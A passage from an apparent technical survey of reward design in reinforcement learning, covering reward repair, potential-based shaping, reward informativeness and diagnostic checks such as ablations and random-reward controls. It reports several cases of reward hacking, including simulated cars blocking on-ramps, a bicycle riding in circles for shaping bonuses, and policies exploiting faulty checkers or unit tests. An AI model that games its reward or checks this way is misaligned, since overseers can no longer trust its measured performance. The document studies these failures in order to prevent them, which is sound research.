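Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a procedure of this kind. They train a policy on the proxy and run it alongside a reference policy, which can be quite poor. A judge compares rollouts from the two, and the method fits a correction to the proxy. Where the proxy agreed with the judge, the correction stays close to zero. Where the two disagreed, the method is biased toward lowering the worse rollout's reward rather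 than raising the better one's, because most exploited flaws give undeserved reward. They then repeat the cycle with the corrected proxy.

The researchers used four environments with known flaws, including the traffic simulator in which cars block the on-ramps to keep average speed high. After correction, the policies beat the reference policy in all four. They also beat policies that used the original proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference. In these cases, correcting the proxy's errors after the policy had exploited them worked better than keeping the policy close to the reference.

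The comparison with a reference policy was essential. A similar method that compared only rollouts from the proxy-trained policy did much worse, even with many comparisons. If the cars block the on-ramp in both rollouts, a preference between them gives little information about blocking. So even when exploration reaches a flaw, the comparisons may not reveal it unless the judge also sees behaviour that avoids it.

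The experimental conditions favoured the reply in some respects. A simulated judge with access to the true reward made the comparisons, and the policies ran in a simulator, where failures harmed nobody. Even so, the repair didn't last in every environment. In the glucose-monitoring task, where the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient, results eventually got worse again when the researchers trained longer on the corrected reward. The judge had checked the reward only on the behaviour of earlier policies, and further training led to behaviour the judge hadn't seen.

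## Reward shaping: bringing the signal to the learner

Unlike exploration, which moves a learner's attempts towards a reward, reward shaping adds reward terms that differ between the attempts the learner already makes, such as a bonus for each metre that a robot gets closer to its target. The learner may then pursue the bonus instead of the task. A theorem from 1999 identifies a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best, but for some learners this form also has no effect on training.

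### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, they add to its reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. By the theorem, adding this term does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potentials are.

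To prove this, take an attempt that visits the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. The added terms sum to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. If states that end an attempt have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this doesn't depend on what the learner did. In attempts that never end, the last term vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Let V(s) be the expected future reward from s under some policy, and Q(s, a) the same quantity if the policy's first action is a. With shaping, these become

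V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every policy at state s by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

Without the condition on final states, which is easy to overlook, a learner could gain by ending its attempt in a state with a high potential. A time limit that cuts an attempt short can have the same effect. Ng and colleagues also show that F must have this form unless one knows more about the task, because any other kind of shaping term changes the optimal policy in at least one task.

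On the ten-step lock, a natural potential is the share of steps completed, so Φ is k/10 after k correct actions and zero once the attempt is over. The table also includes a potential that is 1 in every state before the end and so contains no information about progress. Rewards are not discounted.

| Event | Original reward | Φ = share of steps completed | Φ = 1 until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, except the tenth | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
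| Wrong action after k right ones | 0 | −k/10 | −1 |
| Tenth right action | 1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Total for a failed attempt | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for opening the lock | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first potential, an attempt that fails at the eighth step earns 0.7 on the way and loses 0.7 when it fails.

### What the shaping leaves unchanged

An action's exact advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same. A policy-gradient method with exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with and without shaping.

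Methods that compare whole attempts, such as GRPO and RLOO, don't benefit from shaping either. If all attempts in a group start in the same state, as the answers to one prompt do, shaping shifts every total by −Φ(s₀), which cancels in the comparison. A random policy on the shaped lock therefore gets sixteen identical totals as often as it did without shaping. A developer who logs the individual rewards would see them vary within every attempt, but this variation doesn't affect the update.

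Some methods credit each action with only the rewards that follow it. Shaping changes these sums, because a failed attempt now receives −k/10 instead of 0 from a state with k completed steps. The change is the same for the right and wrong actions in that state, so it cancels on average, but not in any single sample. If an attempt fails at the fifth step, a method that subtracts no baseline makes the second, third and fourth actions less probable even though they were right. Shaping can reduce or increase the noise in such estimates, depending on how well the potential is chosen.

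The same cancellation is useful for removing an unwanted incentive, as in Gao and colleagues' Delta method against padded solutions.

### Short horizons and starting values

Shaping helps learners that don't wait for the end of an attempt. For example, a learner that looks only at its next reward can't tell a right action from a wrong one on the original lock until the tenth step. With Φ as the share of steps completed, a right action earns 0.1 at every step and a wrong one never earns more than 0. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal case, where Φ(s) is the highest value achievable from s, usually written V*(s). The action with the best immediate reward is then also the best in the long run.

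Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so designers approximate it. Klassen gives an example from the original paper, a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight moves away has a potential of −10.

Shaping also affects learners that build up value estimates from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every state and action. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best next action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections, because the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to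 the first learner's error and the higher initial estimates add the same amount to the second's. Their estimates for a state therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action. Since nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates, the two learners also behave alike.

The lock shows how much the starting values can matter. Suppose that a Q-learner starts with estimates of zero, always picks the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. These results hold for any positive learning rate:

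| Potential before the end of an attempt | Attempts until the lock first opens |
|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1,024 on average |
| Share of steps completed | 6.5 on average |
| 1 in every state | At most 11 |
| −1 in every state | Never, unless the first attempt succeeds |

With a potential of 1, a wrong action turns out worse than the learner expected, so it avoids that action after one try. With a potential of −1, the learner expects a negative return, so ending the attempt with a reward of 0 is better than expected, and it repeats the mistake forever. All four reward functions have the same optimal policy and give GRPO the same advantages. Wiewiora cites earlier work that found the same pattern in goal-reaching tasks. Low initial values can make learning time exponential in problem size, while optimistic values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

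Wiewiora concludes that when a learner stores its estimates in a table, one should simply set their initial values and leave the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful for a neural network, because it is harder to give the network chosen initial values in every state.

### When shaping saves samples

If shaping works through value estimates, it should save the most experience where good estimates rule out the most states. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. Their algorithm receives a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal values, with a guarantee that V*(s) is never more than β times Ṽ(s). It multiplies the novelty bonus by Ṽ, so unvisited states with low estimated values attract less exploration, and it caps every value estimate at βṼ. It does not add potential differences to the reward.

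The cap lets the learner abandon whole regions. Suppose the best value achievable from a junction is 0.9, and one corridor leads to a state with a guess of 0.5. If β is 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 0.75, so after enough visits the learner abandons it and everything beyond it. If β is 1.9, the limit is 0.95, so the cap doesn't rule the corridor out.

The theorem bounds the learner's regret, the total reward it loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. The part of the bound that grows with √T depends only on the states that the guess can't rule out. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss is proportional to the number of those states, so a guess that rules out half of a maze halves this bound.

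Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small mazes, using guesses they made by randomly distorting the true values. In a corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, shaping greatly reduced exploration by ruling out the half leading away from the goal. In a corridor that led only towards the goal, it helped much less. Capping the estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonus. Moderate errors in the guesses did little harm, but large ones slowed learning badly in the corridors, where a few states with poor guesses can block the only route.

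These results fit Wiewiora's account and explain why shaping has a better reputation in practice than the theorem by Ng and colleagues would suggest for policy-gradient methods. Gupta and colleagues note that engineers rarely use the potential-based form, so most shaping used in practice lacks the theorem's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Shaping that changes the goal

Suppose the lock's designers give a reward of 0.1 for every correct action and take nothing back after a mistake. Total rewards now vary between attempts, and all sixteen attempts in a group receive the same total in only about one group in 65,000. For a random policy, the gradient has a norm of 0.059, compared with 0.0015 under the original reward. Most of the increase comes from the early steps. The gradient for the tenth step is only about a tenth larger than before, and it grows once the policy reaches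 that step more often.

This bonus is harmless on the lock because every right action is a step towards opening it, and a mistake ends the attempt. It becomes dangerous if the learner can earn it repeatedly. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal worth 100. Each move that doesn't reach the goal loses 1, and the designers add 3 for each move along the row towards the goal. Going one position forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 106, but the bicycle can earn the same amount by going back and forth for 212 steps without arriving. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential, set at 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, moving back loses an extra 3, and each round trip loses 2.

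In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

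Non-potential terms are sometimes appropriate. Bora added a cost for drifting when the robot should have stood still, which was meant to change the optimal policy because the original reward favoured drifting. A potential-based term could not have done this, since by the theorem it leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the original reward is faulty.

### Rewards granted and withheld by mistake

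A shaping bonus for progress that leads nowhere is a false positive, a reward the learner should not have received. A false negative is a reward the learner earned but didn't get. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) argues that false positives do far more harm. A learner that receives an undeserved reward in some state will keep returning to that state. If it misses a deserved reward, it can still learn from other successes.

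The test used a robot arm that had to reach a point in space, with some rewards flipped at random. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. Each condition was run with only two random seeds.

The experiment supports the conclusion better than it supports the argument. Random flips don't favour any particular wrong state, so reaching the target still earned the highest average reward. The damage probably came from noise, since most steps in such a task are failures. If the arm is at the target in 1% of its steps, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about ten undeserved rewards for every deserved one. A false-negative rate of 90% removes nine in ten deserved rewards, but the rest are all correct. A consistent error, like the one that sent the bicycle in circles, should be worse than random flips because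 it doesn't average out.

Lin and colleagues took the idea to its extreme with a reward that has no false positives, because the robot earns it only if its camera image exactly matches the goal image. In a continuous world this never happens, so the reward would be constant and the robot would learn nothing. They therefore relabel past experience. For 45% of the training samples, they replace the goal with the image the robot saw one step later, so that the step counts as a success. For another 45%, they use an image from later in the same attempt, and the last 10% keep the original goal.

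The robot's policy also receives the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching one image can carry over to others. If the best policy reaches some acceptable state in t steps, a policy trained to convergence on the strict reward takes at most t + d, where d is the largest number of steps needed to get from one acceptable state to another.

In simulation, this method performed nearly as well as a learner that knew the true positions of all objects. Only these two reached reasonable accuracy on the hardest task, pushing a rope into a given shape. Rewards based on learned image similarity did worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the robot exploiting places where such rewards are too high. Withholding rewards from some successes is tolerable only if others still earn them, and relabelling guaranteed that in this work.

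### Scoring a reward for a particular learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how useful a given reward is to a given policy, which none of the results so far provides. The measure is for a teacher who already knows a good target policy. They update the learner's policy once with the reward R, then score the new policy by the target policy's advantages under the original reward.

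Computing this directly would require an actual update for every candidate reward, so they derive an approximation. By the chain rule, the effect of R on the result is the effect of R on the learner's parameters times the effect of the parameters on performance. For a small update, one can evaluate the second factor at the current policy. If the learner has a separate parameter for every state and action, and responds only to immediate rewards, the score is, up to constants,

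I(R) = Σₛ d_L(s) d_T(s) Σₐ π(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] [R(s, a) − R̄(s)].

Here d_L(s) and d_T(s) measure how often the learner and the target policy visit state s, π is the learner's policy, and A(s, a) is the target policy's advantage for action a. The bars denote averages over the learner's actions. The product of the two brackets is positive if R gives a better-than-average action an above-average reward. One factor of π(a|s) reflects how often the learner samples the action, and the other reflects how strongly the learner's parameters affect that action's probability.

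A distinction in a state that the learner never visits therefore adds nothing to the score, and neither does one about an action that it never takes. On the lock, the formula gives the following scores, relative to the original reward in each column:

| Reward | Random policy | Policy that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped, Φ = share of steps completed | 204 | 7.8 |
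| Shaped, Φ = 1 until the end | 1,023 | 17 |

The same shaping helps the beginner far more. But these scores apply only to a learner that responds to immediate rewards. For one that takes all future rewards into account, the last bracket becomes the exact advantage under R, which shaping doesn't change, so every entry in the table becomes 1.

Devidze and colleagues allow any reward, not only those derived from potentials, that keeps each action's value at least as far below that of the target policy's choice as the original reward does. On the lock, one point for every right action satisfies this condition. A mistake after k right actions then loses 10 − k points, compared with 1 under the original reward. The target policy stays optimal, and because failed attempts can earn different totals, the reward can help even a method that compares whole attempts. However, the teacher has to know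 the target policy and its values, whereas a potential preserves the optimal policy even if the designer knows nothing about the solution.

The paper proves that, with a bounded reward, a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reaches the target behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. In each round, the best-scoring reward gives the lowest possible value to at least the worst action the learner still uses in each state, so the learner drops that action. Learning is fast because the teacher is in effect telling the learner which actions to drop.

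The experiments used less extreme rewards. In one environment, an agent crosses a grid of four rooms and earns 10 points at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The designed reward had to be constant within each of ten regions, which left 40 numbers to choose. In the other environment, the agent walks along a line, picks up a key and then goes to the goal. The learner was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and the teacher revised the reward during training.

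Learners improved faster with the revised rewards than with the original reward or with rewards that only met the condition on the target policy. The advantage was larger for a group of five learners with different built-in bad habits, such as taking a wrong action half the time at the doorways. Devidze and colleagues averaged over 40 runs in the first environment and 30 in the second, but they report the speed-up only as learning curves. Revising the reward 20 or 200 times less often gave about the same performance with less variation between runs, so the reward apparently doesn't have to track the policy closely.

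The new method outperformed the rewards from their 2021 criterion, among others. That criterion ignores the current policy and measures how soon a bad action's inferiority becomes visible. For each state and each action that isn't optimal, it computes how far the loss visible within h steps falls short of the full long-run loss, for h = 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The score is minus the sum of these shortfalls, so it is at most zero. Shaping with Φ = V* scores zero because the full loss is visible immediately.

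The 2021 criterion weights all states equally, so the tenth step of the lock matters as much as the first, although a random policy gets that far only once in 512 attempts. Equal weighting is sensible for a designer who has to fix the reward in advance for learners of unknown skill. It wastes effort if the reward can have only a few nonzero values and the learner is stuck at a known place.

In the 2021 experiments, Devidze and colleagues also tested rewards at only five chosen states besides the goal. When they set these rewards by hand, with +1 for the best action and −1 for the others, the agent learned suboptimal behaviour, probably because, as with the bicycle, it could collect a reward each time it returned to one of those states. When they optimised the values for the same five states, under a condition that preserves the optimal policy, the agent learned the task well.

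### Learning the potential during training

A designer who has neither a target policy nor a good guess at the values can have the learner estimate the potential. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that plan with a learned model of their environment. The planner simulates many random action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of its final state, and shifts its search towards the highest-scoring ones. If a reward comes only at the end of the task, the model correctly predicts zero reward for almost every sequence. Unless the value estimates differ, almost all the sequences then score the same, and the planner averages a random selection of them. This is the planning equivalent of a group of rollouts with identical rewards.

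SLOPE trains the reward model to predict r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of r. The potential Φ(s) is the highest value that a slowly updated copy of the learner's own value network assigns to any action in state s. If all estimates were exact, the shaping theorem implies that this change could not affect how the planner ranks imagined sequences. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the value of the final state falls by exactly that state's potential, which cancels the remaining Φ term for that state. The benefit must therefore come from how the networks learn. Li and colleagues point out that the reward model now has something to predict at every step, which also trains the networks that encode images and predict the next state.

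SLOPE also makes the value estimates optimistic. During training, it weights an error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when the estimate is too high. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds from some state. The estimate would be 0.10 with equal weights, about 0.12 with τ = 0.55, and 0.50 with τ = 0.9. Performance was best at τ = 0.55 and dropped at high values. If no attempt has succeeded, the estimate is zero for any τ below 1, and the potential is as flat as the progress rewards were on the hard star graphs. SLOPE therefore starts from a small number of demonstrations.

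The guarantee is weaker than for a fixed potential. Li and colleagues prove that, at any point in training, freezing the potential at its current values would leave the optimal policy unchanged. But the potential changes as the value network learns, and the network keeps estimates it formed under earlier potentials.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, after about an hour of training, the success rates over 20 trials were:

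| Method | Press a button | Push a cube | Grasp a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which doesn't plan | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| MoDem, which plans with the original reward | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³, which plans with rewards for stages of the task | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

MoDem is the most informative comparison, because SLOPE builds on its training procedure and both use demonstrations. In grasping, SLOPE succeeded 13 times and MoDem 7. That difference could partly be chance, but SLOPE also did better in simulations on 20 tasks with five runs each. SLOPE also adds two improvements to MoDem's procedure that are unrelated to shaping. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers removed these, but severely when they removed the potential and the optimism instead. They removed those two together, so this test can't separate their effects.

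Li and colleagues also compared SLOPE with three exploration bonuses, one for novelty and two for disagreement among predictions. On a pick-and-place task, the novelty bonus and one of the disagreement bonuses helped considerably, but they needed much more experience than SLOPE. On a peg-insertion task, all three bonuses did worse than no bonus, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Few movements insert a peg, and the bonuses may have rewarded unfamiliar movements that led away from the hole. An optimistic potential can also make dangerous states that the robot has never visited look promising, so Li and colleagues suggest adding a potential that repels the robot from known hazards.

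## How to tell whether a reward is doing anything

A designer who adds shaping terms, penalties and bonuses to a task reward ends up with a total made of several components. The total can rise throughout training while some of the components contribute nothing. Four checks help to find them, here in order of cost:

| Check | Cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each component among comparable rollouts | Logging | Constant components | Components that vary without tracking the goal |
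| Share of groups with mixed outcomes | Logging | Problems that are always failed or always solved | The same |
| Agreement with trusted labels on fresh rollouts | A few hundred labels, repeated during training | Rewards that vary but don't track the goal | Redundant rewards, and errors on behaviour the policy hasn't reached |
| Training again with the component removed, held constant or randomised | Several training runs | Whether the component changed the policy | Effects in situations that the tests don't cover |

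### The spread of each component

The first check is to measure how much each reward component varies among the rollouts that the algorithm compares with one another, which only requires the training program to log each component separately. Suppose a component is 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, whatever the policy writes. Its standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.5, but it is constant within each prompt's group of rollouts, so it has no effect under GRPO or RLOO.

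Within a group, a component r_k accounts for a share Cov(r_k, R)/Var(R) of the variance of the total reward R, and these shares add up to 1. For example, R might be the sum of a correctness score that is 1 for half of the answers and 0 for the rest, a format score that is always 1, and an unrelated style score with a standard deviation of 0.05. Correctness then accounts for about 99% of the variance, style for 1% and format for none. But when all answers in a group are wrong, style accounts for all of the variance, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the small style differences into an update of ordinary size. Averaging the shares over all groups hides this, so it is better to compute them separately for groups without a correct answer.

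### Reward reflection

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated a related check for simulated robots. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, picks the reward whose policy does best at the task, and asks GPT-4 to improve it. Each reward function must output its components separately so that the system can record their values, along with the task score, at several points in training. The next prompt includes these records, a step called reward reflection, and suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping any component that stays nearly constant.

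Changing the scale can help because many of these reward components have the form exp(−T·d), where d is an error and T a parameter. With T = 20, errors of 0.5 and 0.6 earn rewards that differ by only 0.00004. With T = 2, the difference is 0.067, so a policy that still makes large errors has a signal to learn from.

However, a flat line in such a log is ambiguous. One value per checkpoint doesn't show how much the component varies between rollouts. A penalty may also stay at zero because it deters the behaviour, in which case dropping it would let the behaviour return. Ma and colleagues print an example reward whose penalty on an object's rotation speed v is zero up to v = 0.5 and exp(−5(v − 0.5)) above that. The penalty jumps to about 1 just past the threshold but shrinks to 0.007 at v = 1.5, so a logged value near zero could mean that the object barely turns or that it spins fast.

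Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure reflects the whole procedure, which tries up to 400 rewards per task, so it isn't direct evidence for the rule about constant components.

A designer may still need a reward component that contributes nothing to the task score. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the same feedback to design rewards for real robots. A simulated robot can often raise its task score by straining its motors, so a search guided by that score tends to favour rewards without penalties for strain. Adding a penalty afterwards can make the robot overly cautious if the penalty is too large. *DrEureka* therefore put safety instructions in the prompt from the start, so that the language model could balance the safety terms against the others.

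Numerical logs can't show whether a robot pushed a package to its target or threw it there. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used video as well. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it and pushing it, and writes a reward component for each. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The agent keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score and uses the descriptions to revise both the subtasks and the reward.

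Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the policy matched the instruction. On 12 tabletop tasks, the new agent reached 0.90 for success and 0.95 for alignment. Eureka also did well on these, though only the new agent learned to plug in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, the two methods had similar success rates, but the new agent had higher alignment, and Eureka's humanoid threw the package. The alignment measure somewhat favours the new agent because that agent selects rewards using a similar model's judgement of videos. Videos also show only what a policy does, so they can't establish which component caused it.

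### Stalled and saturated runs

For a right-or-wrong reward, the second check is the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards, split into all-wrong and all-right groups.

In Verma's first serious run, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never solved a problem. In a later run, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on hard competition mathematics. About 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily in the others, where the reward averaged 0.48. Verma noticed that average only after drafting the order to stop the run.

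If all problems were equally hard and each got eight attempts, a 70% share of steps with no correct attempt would imply a success rate of at most 4.4%, and the reward in the remaining steps would average at most 0.15. The actual average of 0.48 suggests that many problems were much too hard while others were about the right difficulty.

When a reward curve goes flat, Verma calls the run collapsed if most groups have identical rewards, and saturated if groups still vary but the average is near a ceiling. One run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, levelled off at about 94–95% and counted as saturated. Verma's advice is to change the reward after a collapse and to stop training after saturation. Under these definitions, though, a policy that solves everything has collapsed, whereas in the sense used so far it is saturated. The split between all-wrong and all-right groups avoids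 the confusion:

| Groups when the reward is flat | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly all-wrong since the start | The policy has not reached the signal | Easier problems or partial solutions |
| Increasingly all-right as the reward rose | The policy has used the signal up | Harder problems, or stop |
| Increasingly all-right and all-wrong | Few problems of intermediate difficulty remain | New problems or partial credit |
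| Still often mixed | Noisy rewards, a limit of the model or a fault in training | Check the rewards against labels |

A reward decided by coin toss would pass both quick checks. It has the highest variance a right-or-wrong reward can have, and 99% of groups of eight would be mixed. Real rewards can mislead in the same way. Verma trained a search agent on a reward for word overlap with the right answer. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

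### Labels on fresh samples

The third check compares the reward with trusted labels, such as careful human judgements, on fresh rollouts from the current policy. It should compare rollouts for the same prompt, because these can differ less in quality, making agreement much weaker than across all outputs. About 200 labelled pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a reward that ranks 60% of pairs correctly from one that ranks them at random.

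For a right-or-wrong checker, the result can be a single number. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ₋ the share of right answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the expected reward of an answer as

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · c,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the group's average removes the first term, so J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ measures how much of the true signal remains. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. It doesn't cover a checker that accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, which a policy could learn to exploit.

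These measurements go out of date as the policy changes. One checker in the review rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it accepted 90% of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07 even though the rewards still varied. Averages can also mislead, since the same checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

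The trusted labels also need checking. In one of Verma's tests, a limit of 512 tokens cut the model off while it was still reasoning, and the scoring program mistook an intermediate number for the answer. With this fixed, the trained model scored 90.5% and the starting model 89.5% on 200 problems, a difference well within the margin of error.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Fresh labels are expensive, so developers often rely on a reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on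 RewardBench. They also optimised a policy for the proxy and measured the fraction of the possible gain in true reward that it achieved.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. This is only weak evidence against the third check, because random label flips probably damage a reward model in much the same way everywhere, leaving few local failures for on-policy samples to expose.

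The quality of the test outputs mattered more than which model had written them. The most predictive tests paired highly ranked outputs with middling ones for PPO, and middling outputs with poor ones for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model's judgement of very good outputs matters more. Using more outputs per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same total number of labels.

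Later results from Razin and colleagues and from *RewardBench 2* support the same caution about benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi also cite a theoretical result that, when selecting among many answers, the accuracy ultimately reached depends on how the checker behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy.

### A proxy that failed once training used it

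Even a proxy that agrees closely with the true objective on fresh samples may stop agreeing once a policy is trained on it. In *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting*, Lehuger and Henon-Just (2026) trained a policy to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, a problem from circuit-board manufacturing. The goal was for the policy to find the best packing it could in a million episodes. Testing every saved policy that way took too much computation, so they tried using the best packing from a single episode as a substitute.

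The first reward for each move was the change in the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. In three training runs with versions of this method, the single-episode score ranked a run's saved policies almost exactly as the million-episode test did, with correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91. The correlation fell to 0.83 when the runs were pooled, so the score was better for choosing a policy within a run than for comparing runs.

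They then trained a policy that received a reward only for beating the best packing so far in the episode. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the episode's best packing minus its starting point, so the substitute had become the training objective. The correlation within this run was −0.33. The final policy filled 80.63% of the rectangle, compared with 81.18% under the original reward.

A possible explanation is that a policy which reliably finds a good packing in one episode tries fewer of the unusual arrangements that produce an exceptional packing over a million episodes. The negative correlation comes from the saved policies of a single run with four shapes, so its exact value means little. But the high correlations in the other runs did not predict it. A designer who starts training on a proxy has to measure again afterwards how well it agrees with the goal.

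### Training again without the component

The most direct check is to repeat the training without the reward component. Holding the component constant has the same effect as removing it if the algorithm compares whole rollouts and adds the constant once to each.

Shuffling a component's values among the rollouts of each group can be more informative than only removing the component. Shuffling keeps the spread of the values but breaks their connection with the rollouts. The difference between the normal run and the shuffled run then measures the value of the component's information, and the difference between the shuffled run and a run without the component measures the effect of the added noise.

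Comparing one run with the reward to one run without it is rarely enough to tell whether the reward has an effect. If results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That is more than twice the 0.6-point gap that *DR Tulu* found when it removed its citation reward.

Removing one of two duplicate rewards also changes little, so a designer who suspects duplication should try removing both. If a penalty applies only to situations that never arise in the tests, learners trained with and without it will look alike even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

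### Improvement under random rewards

A rise in the training reward doesn't show that the policy has improved. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Improvement on new problems is better evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the reward was informative.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Without the random control, readers would have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to rewarding correct answers. The result depended strongly on the model, and random rewards often gave no improvement in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

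A random reward has an expected gradient of zero by the covariance identity, but individual updates are not zero, and standard algorithms modify them. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which usually limits how much an update can change a token's probability to about 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping can therefore favour behaviour that is already common. In this model, such behaviour included writing out program code as a form of reasoning without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

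Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their experiments with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards often improved the model without clipping and sometimes made it worse with clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is less persuasive than the experiments, because the unclipped part averages out under random rewards while a small bias can accumulate.

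Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their answers in a harmful way. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains. But in their theory, correct answers receive an average advantage of zero, so it explains why strong models suffer less harm, not why they improve.

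Another explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The shift to code can't fully explain the gains either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never used code.

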